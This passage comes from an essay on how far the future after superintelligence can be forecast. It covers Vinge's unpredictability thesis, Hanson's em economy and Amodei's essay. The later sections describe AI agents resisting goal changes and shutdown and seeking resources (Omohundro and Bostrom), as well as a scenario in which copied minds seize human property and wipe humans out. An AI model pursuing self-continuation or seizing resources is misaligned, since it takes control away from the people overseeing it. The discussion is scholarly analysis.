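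In 1955, von Neumann knew that the effects of deliberately changing the climate would be hard to predict in detail, but he thought scientists would soon know enough. He could hardly have allowed for what the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1963, that in some simple models of moving air, tiny differences at the start grow until they ruin a detailed forecast. He did see that people could change the climate without trying to, since he mentioned that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit.

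Von Neumann was more cautious about society. He wrote that experience shows that even smaller technological changes transform political and social relationships, that nobody can work out these transformations in advance, and that most "first guesses" about them are wrong. The Institute for Advanced Study has reprinted the passage in *Of Historical Note*. He didn't list any wrong guesses, but his claim fits the low scores of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein for their predictions about the economy and culture.

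### The car and the suburb

Von Neumann remarked that the first cars looked like buggies. People's first guesses about cars likewise pictured a familiar street without the horses. In 1899, Scientific American expected motor cars to make city streets clean, quiet and restful. This was sensible when horses were covering the streets with manure, and the manure did disappear. But it assumed that people would keep living in the same places and making the same journeys.

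When cars made travel faster, many workers moved farther from their jobs instead of shortening their commutes. Von Neumann helps to explain why. He observed that human habits and reaction times change slowly, so when a technology makes something faster, people tend to do it on a larger scale rather than finish sooner. Suppose workers will spend half an hour travelling to work. On foot, at 5 km an hour, they can live up to 2.5 km away, within an area of about 20 square kilometres. By car, at 40 km an hour, they can live up to 20 km away, within an area of about 1,260 square kilometres, which is 64 times as large. A forecaster who expected cars to shorten the journey to work would have failed to predict the growth of suburbs.

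The car helped create the suburb, along with several other inventions. Trams and railways had already carried some families out of the city. Refrigerators then let families shop once a week, so a few large shops with car parks could replace many small ones within walking distance. Telephones and electricity made a house far from the centre less isolated. Each of these inventions was useful by itself, but together they made a way of life that none would have produced alone. The number of possible combinations grows quickly as technologies are added. Ten technologies form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, not counting larger groups.

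American suburbs also owe a lot to decisions that had little to do with cars. In 1934, during the Great Depression, the US government began insuring mortgages to revive lending and building. Its rules favoured new detached houses in white neighbourhoods over flats and older or mixed districts. After the Second World War, millions of returning soldiers needed homes, and builders put up whole suburbs of the kind banks could safely finance. In 1956, Congress agreed to pay 90 per cent of the cost of a national motorway network. By 1970, more Americans lived in suburbs than in central cities.

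Families who could reach work only by car then had good reason to vote for more roads, and towns wrote rules that required parking and kept shops away from houses. The arrangement had begun partly as a response to a banking crisis, but it became expensive to change.

A model shows how early accidents can have such lasting effects. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After thousands of draws, the share of red balls hardly changes, but it is equally likely to have settled anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, and the first few draws influence where it settles the most. Wells's sand behaves differently because the grains don't copy one another. Society is more like the urn when builders build what banks will finance and banks finance what builders have built before, and adding more people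 doesn't make the result easier to predict.

Other rich countries had the same cars and ended up with different cities. In the Netherlands, the 1973 oil crisis and protests about children killed in traffic helped turn governments towards cycling, while many Dutch towns were still compact enough for it. So a forecaster in 1900 who knew exactly how fast and cheap cars would become could not have worked out from that alone whether a family in 1980 would drive or cycle to the shops.

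H. G. Wells foresaw part of the social response to faster travel. In *Anticipations* (1901), he predicted that by 2000 a Londoner might be able to choose a home almost anywhere in southern or eastern England and still treat it as a suburb. He reasoned that people want space and gardens, and that faster travel would let them have both without giving up the city. He was broadly right, though he wrote when few people had ever ridden in a car. Economists still explain the spread of cities in much the same way.

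A forecaster who knows what people want and what is stopping them can often predict the general direction of their response once the obstacle is gone. The forecast becomes less reliable when it also describes details such as mortgages, parking rules and shops.

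## Does superhuman intelligence make the future unknowable?

H. G. Wells could predict what Londoners would do with faster travel because he knew that people like space and gardens. If minds far more capable than ours make the important decisions, forecasters may not know what those minds like or what they can do. Some writers conclude that nobody can predict anything useful about the world after superintelligence, a view called the unpredictability thesis.

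### The wall and the goldfish

Vernor Vinge came to the thesis partly through writing novels. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Even a story about an empire of several planets seemed to need characters who were more than human.

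Vinge thought the future would be hard to imagine because of "strong superhumanity", meaning minds that are better than ours in kind. He thought "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that only runs faster, would be easier to imagine. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, and perhaps to copy, merge and resize parts of themselves. Laws, marriages and contracts assume that one mind stays with one person, so a forecast that extends them into that world could be wrong from the start.

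Vinge also said, as quoted by Robin Hanson, that we would be as "permanently clueless" about posthumans as goldfish are about us. A goldfish has no idea that mortgages exist, so it can't form even a mistaken belief about its owner's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky took a similar view in 1998. He thought people imagine life after the singularity by changing one thing about today's world and leaving the rest alone, as the merchant of 1450 did when he imagined larger ships but the same counting-house. The things they leave unchanged also have causes, such as evolution, limited resources and conflicts between separate people, and superintelligence might remove any of them. Asked what life would be like afterwards, Yudkowsky answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

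These comparisons illustrate the thesis, but they don't show that we are in the goldfish's position. A familiar chess argument comes closer to a proof. Suppose an amateur could always predict a grandmaster's next move. She could then play those moves herself and win as often as the grandmaster does. So anyone who plays worse than a grandmaster must sometimes fail to predict a grandmaster's moves. If we replace the grandmaster with a superintelligence, and chess with everything that matters, it seems that nobody could predict what the superintelligence would do.

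### How much the proof rules out

Eugene Leitl made the same argument on the Extropians' mailing list in July 1998. In a passage quoted in *Re: The Singularity*, he says that if he could understand a superintelligence to any meaningful extent, it wouldn't be one, or he would be its peer. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, later turned the idea into a short proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
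2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

The proof rules out a perfect forecast of every decision, but it leaves useful forecasts possible. Step 1 is about all of the superintelligence's decisions, so if it is false, a person must get at least one of them wrong. A forecaster who correctly predicted 999 decisions out of 1,000 would not contradict the proof. Yampolskiy says that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of such a system, even knowing its final goals, but that statistical predictions can still do better than chance.

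The move from step 1 to step 3 also needs an extra assumption, that the person predicts by solving the same problems as the superintelligence. People often predict decisions in other ways. A woman who has been married to a physicist for thirty years may know that he will order the fish, without knowing any physics. An amateur with a copy of a chess program can run it on an identical computer and read off its next move, provided that the program makes no random choices. Nobody would call her a grandmaster. (This trick is little help to a forecaster today, since running a copy of a superintelligence would mean having one already.)

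Yampolskiy connects his proof with older results about computers, which have similar limits. Rice's theorem, for example, implies that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever produce a particular output. But some programs are easy to predict, such as one that only prints "hello" and stops. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's work on simple simulated systems whose exact behaviour one can learn only by running them step by step. They could still predict the large-scale behaviour of some of these systems by ignoring the small details, much as Wells hoped to predict the heap without following the grains.

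### Predicting the winner without the moves

By 2008, Yudkowsky had come to think that a smarter mind was partly predictable. Yampolskiy quotes him on the "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes" that comes with intelligence. A bad chess player can be nearly certain that the world champion will beat her, even though she can't predict the champion's moves.

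The rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo puts numbers on this. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. With a gap of 400 points, E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should therefore score about 91 points, for example by winning 82 games and drawing 18.

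The formula contains no information about individual moves. If a spectator could guess half of the stronger player's moves on average, her chance of guessing all of them in a 40-move game would be 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If she could guess 80 per cent, it would still be only about one in 7,500.

As the rating gap between the players widens, the result becomes easier to predict. The stronger player's expected score is 0.76 when the gap is 200 points and 0.99 when it is 800. But the moves usually become harder for a weak spectator to guess, because she can't see the stronger player's reasons for choosing them.

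A thought experiment by Yudkowsky separates predicting the moves from predicting the result. The spectator writes down the probability of each move the champion might make, and a random device then plays in the champion's place, choosing each move with the probability she gave it. Her forecasts of single moves are as reliable for the device as they were for the champion. But she would expect the device to play much worse, because it picks among her guesses at random. She is confident in the champion's result because she knows the champion chooses moves in order to win.

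Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by how much an event changes an observer's beliefs. Suppose our spectator gives White a 90 per cent chance of winning, and White then gives up a queen for no reason she can see. If she trusts White enough to keep her estimate at 90 per cent, her surprise about the result is zero, even though she would never have guessed the move. If she lowers her estimate to 50 per cent, her surprise is 0.74 bits.

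Yampolskiy points out that even the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue and the quiz-playing computer Watson knew only that their systems would try to win, not what they would decide at each turn. In its televised match in 2011, Watson answered "Toronto" in a category about American cities but still won easily.

### Knowing the goal and trusting the ability

A forecast of this kind depends on knowing what the player wants. If a grandmaster has decided to let a child win, the Elo formula will still wrongly give the grandmaster a very high chance of winning. With a superintelligence, a forecaster would have to know its actual goal, which could differ from the one its designers meant to give it.

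The forecaster also needs a reason to trust the player's ability. In chess, a rating based on the results of many games provides one. Deep Blue's developers knew that it would try to beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in February 1996, but it lost the match by four points to two. An improved version beat him the next year. We have no record of results for superintelligence. We defined it as better than people at nearly everything, but we can't infer from that whether a particular task would be easy, barely possible or impossible for it.

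Chess is also unusually simple because both players know every legal move, while in most of life people don't know all the options. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital, an online reference work on AI, on agents that can win by means we couldn't invent and wouldn't understand if we glimpsed them in advance. One reason to expect this is that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth could do, although both had the same kind of brain. A tenth-century commander might have guessed that an army from a thousand years later would beat his own, but he would not have known to expect an attack from the air.

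Even a correct forecast of the result can leave out most of what we want to know. If we predict that White will win a chess game, we still don't know which pieces will be left on the board. Similarly, if we know that a superintelligence wants to end malaria and is able to do it, we can predict that malaria will end. But it could use a vaccine, alter the mosquitoes, drain the marshes or move everyone to the coast, and a family living beside a marsh would have a very different life in each case. Yampolskiy makes the related argument that any desirable state of the world can be reached along countless paths, most of which have unwanted side effects. A detailed forecast of daily life is largely a forecast of the path and its side effects, which are the hardest parts to predict.

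### Are we like the goldfish?

Much of the debate that Hanson organised in 1998 was about the goldfish analogy. In his own comment, reprinted in 2013 with those of Brin, Chislenko and others, Hanson denied that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with each unable to understand those well above it. He thought goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly, and by writing things down and working in groups they can manage systems too complex for any one person. He pointed out how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. He therefore thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a wall.

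Damien Sullivan, another commenter, compared minds with computers. Large and small computers differ in speed and memory, but with enough time and storage, either can in principle run the same programs, while a wristwatch can't. He thought human minds are already like computers rather than wristwatches, so an open-minded person with enough time and data could understand anything a superintelligence did. But a person checking one step per second would need about 32 years to check one second of work by a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

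Hanson and Sullivan give good reasons to think that we could understand a great deal about superhuman minds if someone explained it to us, but working it out beforehand is a different task. Hanson conceded that understanding the most competitive new minds might require concepts that nobody had yet developed, though he saw little reason to think that people couldn't learn or develop them. A forecaster would need those concepts now. The merchant of 1450 had the same problem, because he could have followed an explanation of software but had no one to give it to him.

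Hal Finney questioned the animal comparison, writing that insects may understand nothing, but their instincts still contain a rough model of the world that in some ways works on us. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is wise because some people try to catch them. Lice and cockroaches have lived off humans successfully without knowing anything about our thoughts. So even a creature as far below its neighbours in intelligence as insects are below us could get a few important things right about them.

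This is a good reply to the claim that we could know nothing at all, but it gives less reason to think we would know much. Insects got these instincts because their ancestors lived among large animals for millions of years, and those with worse instincts died. We have no such history with superintelligence. Even a long history can leave a species unprepared for something new, as when lice that had lived on humans for millennia first encountered insecticide.

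### What "unpredictable" would have to mean

The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". Prediction rarely requires certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good reason to think it very likely. Nielsen considered an event predictable to some extent if we don't give every possible outcome the same probability. He called it ridiculous to claim that we could make no useful predictions about a world dominated by artificial intelligence, though he accepted that our predictions might be much less reliable than before. He thought we could at least rule out some futures.

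Giving every outcome equal odds is even harder to defend than Nielsen suggested, because the odds depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If the two outcomes are that people still live on Earth in 2200 and that they don't, each gets a 50 per cent chance. If we then split the second into extinction and emigration, the chance that people still live on Earth falls to a third, although we have learned nothing new. So someone who claims to know nothing about the future can't express this simply by treating all outcomes alike.

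But beating equal odds is a low standard. If there are a thousand equally likely futures and a law of physics excludes half of them, the chance of each remaining future rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. That counts as a prediction in Nielsen's sense, and it could be valuable to an engineer, but it wouldn't help much in describing an ordinary day in London. Nielsen himself wasn't sure we could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, since such forecasts are difficult even for our own society.

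He also questioned whether superintelligent machines would run everything. Humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant form of life on Earth, because they mostly compete for different things. If superintelligent machines pursued things that people don't want, parts of human life might go on much as before and stay about as predictable as they are now. The unpredictability thesis therefore requires both that we can't predict a superintelligence and that it controls, or at least disturbs, whatever we are trying to forecast.

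Alexander Chislenko thought the limit of prediction was more like a horizon than a wall, because its position depends on where the observer stands. He wrote that by 1998 society had already become too complicated for most people to predict, while research organisations might come to understand it better than anyone had before. If he was right, there is no single date beyond which the future is unknowable, and some people can predict further ahead than others.

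### If the thesis were true

As Nick Bostrom noticed, the thesis that knowledge of the world after the singularity "cannot be had" is stronger than the claim that we have little of it. Someone who believed the thesis would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well. For example, a government that could not foresee any effect of its actions on the world afterwards could not expect better results from a careful research programme than from a reckless one, and might as well choose the cheaper one.

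Anders Sandberg worried that people too often ended discussions by saying that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, just as some believers end a discussion by calling an event the will of God. He thought this also encouraged people to feel helpless. Hanson agreed. He reported that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what came after the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

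Bostrom and Sandberg show that the thesis would be discouraging, but that is not evidence that it is false. Their argument works better against people who assert the thesis and then give advice, as Vinge did in 1993. He wrote that we have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and can make events less harmful, though he admitted that it might not be obvious how to do so. But if he had meant "unknowable" strictly, he would have had no basis for thinking that one action was better than another.

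Bostrom also argued that we might be able to predict much of what posthumans do even if we can't imagine what it feels like to be one, a distinction missing from Vinge's goldfish comparison. Zoologists, for example, can predict where bats will feed at dusk, though nobody knows what it is like to find a moth by its echo. Bostrom thought the values of those who built the first superintelligence could help predict what it would do.

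### What Vinge answered

Vinge was used to the objection that nobody could build a machine as intelligent as a person. The commenters mostly accepted that someone could, but attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. In his reply, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that any mind with human-level understanding could grasp higher minds at least in a general way. He gave several reasons for doubting it, then apologised because some of them depended on assumptions about what superhumanity would be like, and especially on analogies with distributed computer systems, in which many machines share the work.

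Vinge had to assume something about superhuman minds to explain why we can't know what they are like, which is awkward for anyone who defends the strong thesis.

His intuition was still that the strong version was right, but he said he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. He described a creature whose consciousness is no deeper than a human's but whose intuition is extraordinarily good. It would unconsciously coordinate vast amounts of information, as our brains do on a smaller scale. We might understand its explanations of what it wanted and still be unable to guess what its intuition would suggest next.

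Hanson had asked Vinge to rebuke his fans, but Vinge did not. He said that if the change came slowly enough for people to influence it, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death". Vinge had once suggested that any goal people could state and objectively measure might be attainable after a singularity, but he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that weren't.

Hanson still wanted an argument he could test, although Yudkowsky had told him that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract for anyone to check. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, a message of 11 September 1998, Hanson (1998) wrote that if Vinge couldn't or wouldn't defend his claims, he would settle for general agreement that Vinge "hasn't supported his vision with a coherent analysis". Five days later, Vinge posted his two modest claims to the list, one of which was that progress would become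 "qualitatively less understandable".

### Less knowable than before

Only that modest claim holds up, and Vinge thought it was "still very credible" after reading his critics. People can't expect to predict every decision of a mind much more capable than theirs. They may fail to imagine its methods, and they will usually know less about the side effects than about the goal. Predictions about a world shaped by such a mind should therefore be less reliable than similar predictions about a world that people run. How much less depends on what we know about the mind's goals and abilities, and on how much of the world it controls.

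The strong version also can't support the broad claim. If we knew nothing about what a superintelligence would do, we couldn't rule out that it would leave people alone, or even protect farms, marriages and parliaments from further change. Someone who predicts that human life will be transformed beyond recognition is claiming to know something about the world after superintelligence.

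## What can be said in advance about life after a singularity?

Claims about the world after a singularity range from limits on the speed of messages to the wages of copied workers. The firmest claims come from physics and mathematics, but we can infer almost nothing about daily life from them. Claims become less certain the more closely they describe how anyone would live.

### Limits from physics and mathematics

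Michael Nielsen argued in 1998 that forecasters could at least rule out some futures, and he gave several examples. Einstein's special theory of relativity implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past. Nobody has observed such a signal, and physicists have strong theoretical reasons to think one is impossible. If they are right, a superintelligence can't send one either. Light takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, depending on where the planets are. So if people live on Mars in 2200, they won't be able to chat by telephone with friends on Earth, however advanced their technology is.

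In 1982, two groups of researchers showed that no device can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state (the full physical description of a particle of light, for example). Their proof used only facts physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that we can learn a lot about the limits of future technologies without knowing what those technologies will be, and that we probably haven't found all the limits that follow from theories we already have.

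Some limits come from mathematics alone. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, a computer must work out the output of a huge network of switches from a short description of it. If the description numbers the switches with 100 binary digits, the network can have 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰. A machine that worked through a billion billion switches a second would need about 40,000 years. Ten more digits would make the job take about a thousand times longer. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve every such problem in a time that stays practical as the descriptions get longer. Nielsen said the same of quantum computers, but that depends on an unproven assumption that most experts accept.

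*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, adds chaotic systems to the list. Amodei expects even very powerful AI to predict them only slightly further ahead than we can. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, they grow about a thousandfold in twenty days, so measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would keep the forecast useful for only about twenty days longer. Nobody could predict in January whether it would rain on a particular day in July, unless someone had learned to control the weather.

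These claims assume that our physics is right. In 1450, scholars who followed Aristotle would have told the merchant that a vacuum was impossible, but two centuries later Huygens designed an engine that used a partial vacuum. Modern physical laws have passed far more precise tests than Aristotle's did, so we have much better reason to rely on them. But we can't use them alone to predict whether people will live happily after a singularity or die out, because they are consistent with both outcomes.

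### Goals and competition

A forecaster who wants to say more has to assume something about what the new minds will want. Nick Bostrom predicted in 1998 that a superintelligence would start to colonise space in every direction at a large fraction of the speed of light.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012, that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same things as means to those goals. Suppose one machine is built to prove theorems and another to turn as much matter as possible into park benches. Both will do better if they keep running, if nobody changes their goals, and if they have more energy and raw material. Most of the energy and material within reach is not on Earth, so both would have a reason to expand into space.

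The argument works best for goals without a natural stopping point. A machine whose goal is to prove one theorem may need very little and can stop when it has finished. Gathering resources must also be worth the effort and risk, and a machine that expects people to resist might do better not to try. Only one of many superintelligences has to expand for Bostrom's prediction to come true, but if there is only one, whether it expands depends on its goals.

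Bostrom also thought that if several independent agents were competing, one could predict some of their behaviour from economists' usual assumptions about rationality. Even small differences between competing agents can matter. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 9 per cent because it spends more on music. After 500 years, the faster one has about 96 times as much as the slower one. So a forecaster might expect most resources to end up with agents who spend little on anything that doesn't help them grow. That expectation holds only if the competition lasts for centuries, without one agent winning outright or the agents agreeing to stop, and Bostrom suspected that there might not be competing agents at all.

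His most ambitious suggestion was the track hypothesis, that history will settle onto one of a fairly small number of tracks, each leading to the world that best satisfies a particular set of values. He reasoned that people will build the first superintelligence, so they can influence what it values. In his view, it will have no reason to change its most basic values, and its technology will let it reshape the world to fit them. To predict the outcome, we would need to work out what the builders will want.

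Each step could fail. The builders may fail to give the machine the values they intended, as Bostrom acknowledged, though he thought this would take a serious mistake. The machine may not gain enough control to reshape the world. If it has competitors, it may have to spend its resources on keeping up with them, which the music lovers did not do. The track hypothesis is therefore most plausible when one agent is in charge, while the economic predictions require several agents.

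Even someone who knew the builders' values might not be able to describe the result. Bostrom, for example, didn't know what a universe containing as much pleasure as possible would look like.

### A world of copied minds

Robin Hanson, who had begged Vinge in 1998 to stop calling the future unknowable, has made the most thorough attempt at a detailed forecast. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) starts from a single invention: engineers scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. The model, which Hanson calls an em (short for emulation), has the same mental habits as the person scanned. Anyone with the hardware can copy it or run it faster or slower. Hanson thinks ems could exist within about a century.

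Two more assumptions keep the ems close to human. The first is that brains are still poorly understood, so engineers can make only small changes to them. The second is that other kinds of AI are "less than halfway to human level abilities" when ems arrive, so employers need ems for a long time.

Hanson treats ems as people in unusual circumstances and asks what standard findings in economics, physics and psychology imply about them. Where he has to choose a number, he picks the most likely one or one that keeps the analysis simple. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

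Hanson's prediction about wages shows how this works. Suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run and earns $20. Someone can profit by making another copy to do the same work, and people will keep copying until the extra workers drive the wage down towards $1. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of the hardware. A worldwide agreement to limit copying could prevent this, but it would require a lot of surveillance.

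Because he predicts low wages, Hanson expects short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, to do most of the work. An em that works 12 hours a day and rests for 12 uses two hours of hardware for every hour of work, while a fresh copy that stops for good when it finishes its task uses only one. He thinks ems will see the end of a spur as something they choose not to remember rather than as a death.

The speed of light affects where ems live. A typical working em runs at 1,000 times human speed, so a tenth of a millisecond feels like a tenth of a second, close to a human reaction time. Light travels 30 km in that time. Since signals must go there and back, two such ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their hardware is within about 15 km of each other. We can infer this detail of daily life from a physical limit only because Hanson has already assumed who the inhabitants are and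 how fast they think.

He also expects the economy to double every few weeks. We can build machines quickly, but a new worker takes about twenty years to grow up. If factories could make workers as fast as they make machines, the economy could double about as fast as factories can copy themselves.

### Hanson and his critics

*Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on aleph.se, predicted that most readers would disagree with large parts of the book. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, the economist whose cautious predictions had all come true, was one reader who did.

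In a list of ten criticisms on Econlib (2016), Caplan calls the growth forecast the "single craziest claim" in Hanson's book. He quotes Hanson's evidence, a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Hanson also argues from history that growth sped up enormously when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming. Hanson calls this a "weak clue", but thinks a similar jump would mean a doubling time of between a week and a month. The rest of the book assumes a month, which would make the economy 4,096 times larger in a year.

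Caplan objects that hundreds of bottlenecks, such as zoning rules and shortages of key resources, would slow growth. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate, and in a later post on Econlib he says that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence needed to claim the economy would double every month. Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have made the same objection before farming or industry began. Obstacles delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He adds that a city or nation that overcame the obstacles to ems might quickly dominate the world.

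In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson says that growth rates have twice jumped by a factor of more than fifty. An economy that grows by 3.5 per cent a year doubles in about 20 years, so growth fifty times as fast would double it in about five months. Doubling every month would require growth about 240 times as fast. Two past jumps make Caplan's confidence look excessive, but they give us little reason to expect a doubling time of one month rather than five, or to be sure that there will be a third jump.

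The longest argument was about which people would become ems. Caplan points out that employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group, and he sees no reason they wouldn't pick humble workaholics and treat them as slaves. Hanson replies that threats of pain seem to motivate only routine physical work, and that the most productive people today are not docile. He adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect good treatment or die against their will.

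The psychiatrist Scott Alexander "really liked" the book (*Book Review*, Slate Star Codex, 2016), but he thinks employers would go further than Hanson expects. Hanson's *Alexander on Age of Em* quotes his prediction that they would soon remove ems' sexual desire and use drugs to stop them from thinking about anything except the task. Hanson replies that breaks make people more productive, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love helps people form useful relationships. This is good evidence about workers whose brains nobody can edit, but an employer who could try a thousand changes on a thousand copies of the same worker might discover things that no study of offices has found. Hanson's answer therefore depends on his assumption that few changes to a brain would be useful.

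To find out how much this mattered, Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan had earlier said at least 90 per cent of the details were wrong, and after the check he said 80 per cent. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson sets aside four of the 23 passages Caplan chose, because Caplan had misread them, couldn't judge them or was arguing about a word. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the other 19, or 63 per cent. Six of those 12 disagreements came from his belief that ems would be like robots, and if those six are not counted as disagreements, the figure falls to about 32 per cent.

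Neither man is a neutral judge, and an audit like this measures how much two economists agree rather than how accurate the forecast is. Still, it shows how much a detailed forecast can depend on one premise. If Caplan is right about who gets copied, most of Hanson's predictions about how ems make friends and argue with each other will be wrong for the same reason.

They also disagreed about what would happen to ordinary humans. Hanson thinks humans couldn't earn wages but might live comfortably on their investments, much as retired people do now. Caplan replies that ems would live through thousands of years in one human year. Purely as an illustration, he supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, which would bring the risk to about 40 per cent after a hundred generations. In his follow-up on Econlib, he concludes that humans would probably be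 wiped out within a year, although by his own figures the risk takes two years to pass 50 per cent. Hanson calls human survival no more than "a reasonable hope", and says he can tell us little about what follows the em era, which he expects to last only a year or two.

### What language models change

An early review, Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), was most doubtful about the assumption that human-level intelligence would remain hard to understand. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have strengthened that doubt, since they learn from enormous amounts of text without copying anyone's brain. According to Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, by 2025 AI systems could talk knowledgeably on any subject and were surpassing the best people in mathematics and programming competitions. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Amodei thinks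 doing so is almost certainly possible in principle, but would probably take more than five to ten years even with powerful AI.

This doesn't strictly refute Hanson, because his assumption is about how good other AI will be when ems arrive. He also briefly considers faster AI progress as a variation on his main scenario. He was still presenting the book's argument at a Foresight Institute (2023) workshop on brain emulation. But if other machines can do most human work before anyone can copy a brain, employers will have much less use for ems, and the world he describes may never exist.

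Some of Hanson's reasoning about ems would still apply to language models. His argument about wages requires only workers that can be copied cheaply, so people who compete with language models for the same work would face the same low wages. His argument about growth also requires robots or people to do the physical work. But his predictions about marriage, religion, retirement and swearing depend on minds that tire, age and fall in love as ours do, and a language model can write convincingly about being exhausted without needing rest.

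### Ten years with a country of geniuses

Amodei's essay covers a much shorter period, the first five to ten years after "powerful AI". By this he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. His company sells AI systems, so he has a financial interest in hopeful predictions, and he acknowledges that they can sound like propaganda.

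He doesn't expect the world to change within days, because cells grow at their own speed, many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and governments and patients change their habits slowly. For each subject, he asks to what extent greater intelligence would help and what would still hold progress back.

He is most confident about biology. He estimates that scientists make about one major discovery a year that opens up a whole field, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress. He thinks more talent could speed them up at least tenfold, partly because scientists often could have made them sooner. They had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

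This assumes that the rest of biology speeds up as well. If the discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while everything else continues at its present pace, overall progress is only 5.5 times as fast. Five to ten years would then bring 28 to 55 years of progress, which would still be extraordinary.

The essay mixes predictions of what people will be able to do with predictions of what society will do, and with hopes.

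| What Amodei describes | Kind of statement | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 | Capability | Many more discoveries, with experiments running side by side |
| Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases | Capability | Better vaccines and drugs |
| Cures for most mental illness | Capability | Much better ways to measure and alter brains |
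| Lives of about 150 years | Capability | Treatments that slow ageing |
| About half of the health benefits reaching the poorest countries in 5 to 10 years | Social outcome | Governments, charities and willing patients |
| Pensions and health care becoming much easier to pay for | Social outcome | How long people work |
| Growth of 20 per cent a year in poor countries | Hope | Good policy and fast-spreading technology |
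| Democracies gaining a lasting advantage | Hope | Cooperation between companies and governments |

Even some of the capabilities go beyond the trends he cites. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87 per cent in a century, and the 95 per cent reduction he thinks possible would take almost 150 years. He calls a second doubling of life expectancy "on trend" because it almost doubled in the twentieth century. But he admits the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, so the next doubling would need different kinds of treatment.

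Amodei's prediction about pensions shows how hard it is to infer social outcomes from a new capability. He expects the ratio of workers to retired people to change drastically, which should help governments pay for pensions. But if people live to 150 and still retire at 65, there will be far fewer workers for each retired person. The ratio improves only if people work for decades longer, and medical advances alone aren't enough to predict whether they will want to, or whether AI will leave them any paid work.

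Amodei calls economic growth of 20 per cent a year a "dream scenario" rather than the default outcome. He says it would raise income per head in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 to China's present level in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Reaching China's level of roughly $13,000 would therefore take slightly more than ten years, and longer if the population kept growing.

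Amodei is even more cautious about politics, and sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will naturally favour democracy or peace. His greater caution here fits the record of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, who predicted inventions better than their effects on society. He says at the start of his essay that he hopes to capture the flavour of what will happen "even if most details end up being wrong".

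The Second Thoughts essay, which came later and quotes Amodei, looks much further ahead. In its scenario, a company or nation lands 10,000 robots on the asteroid Ceres in 2055. The robots double in number every year until 2065 and every six months after that, reaching ten trillion by 2075, alongside ten trillion digital minds doing research. The scenario is meant to show that machines might avoid obstacles such as planning permission by working where nobody lives. The essay says that in reality "something much more complicated and clever and stupid will happen".

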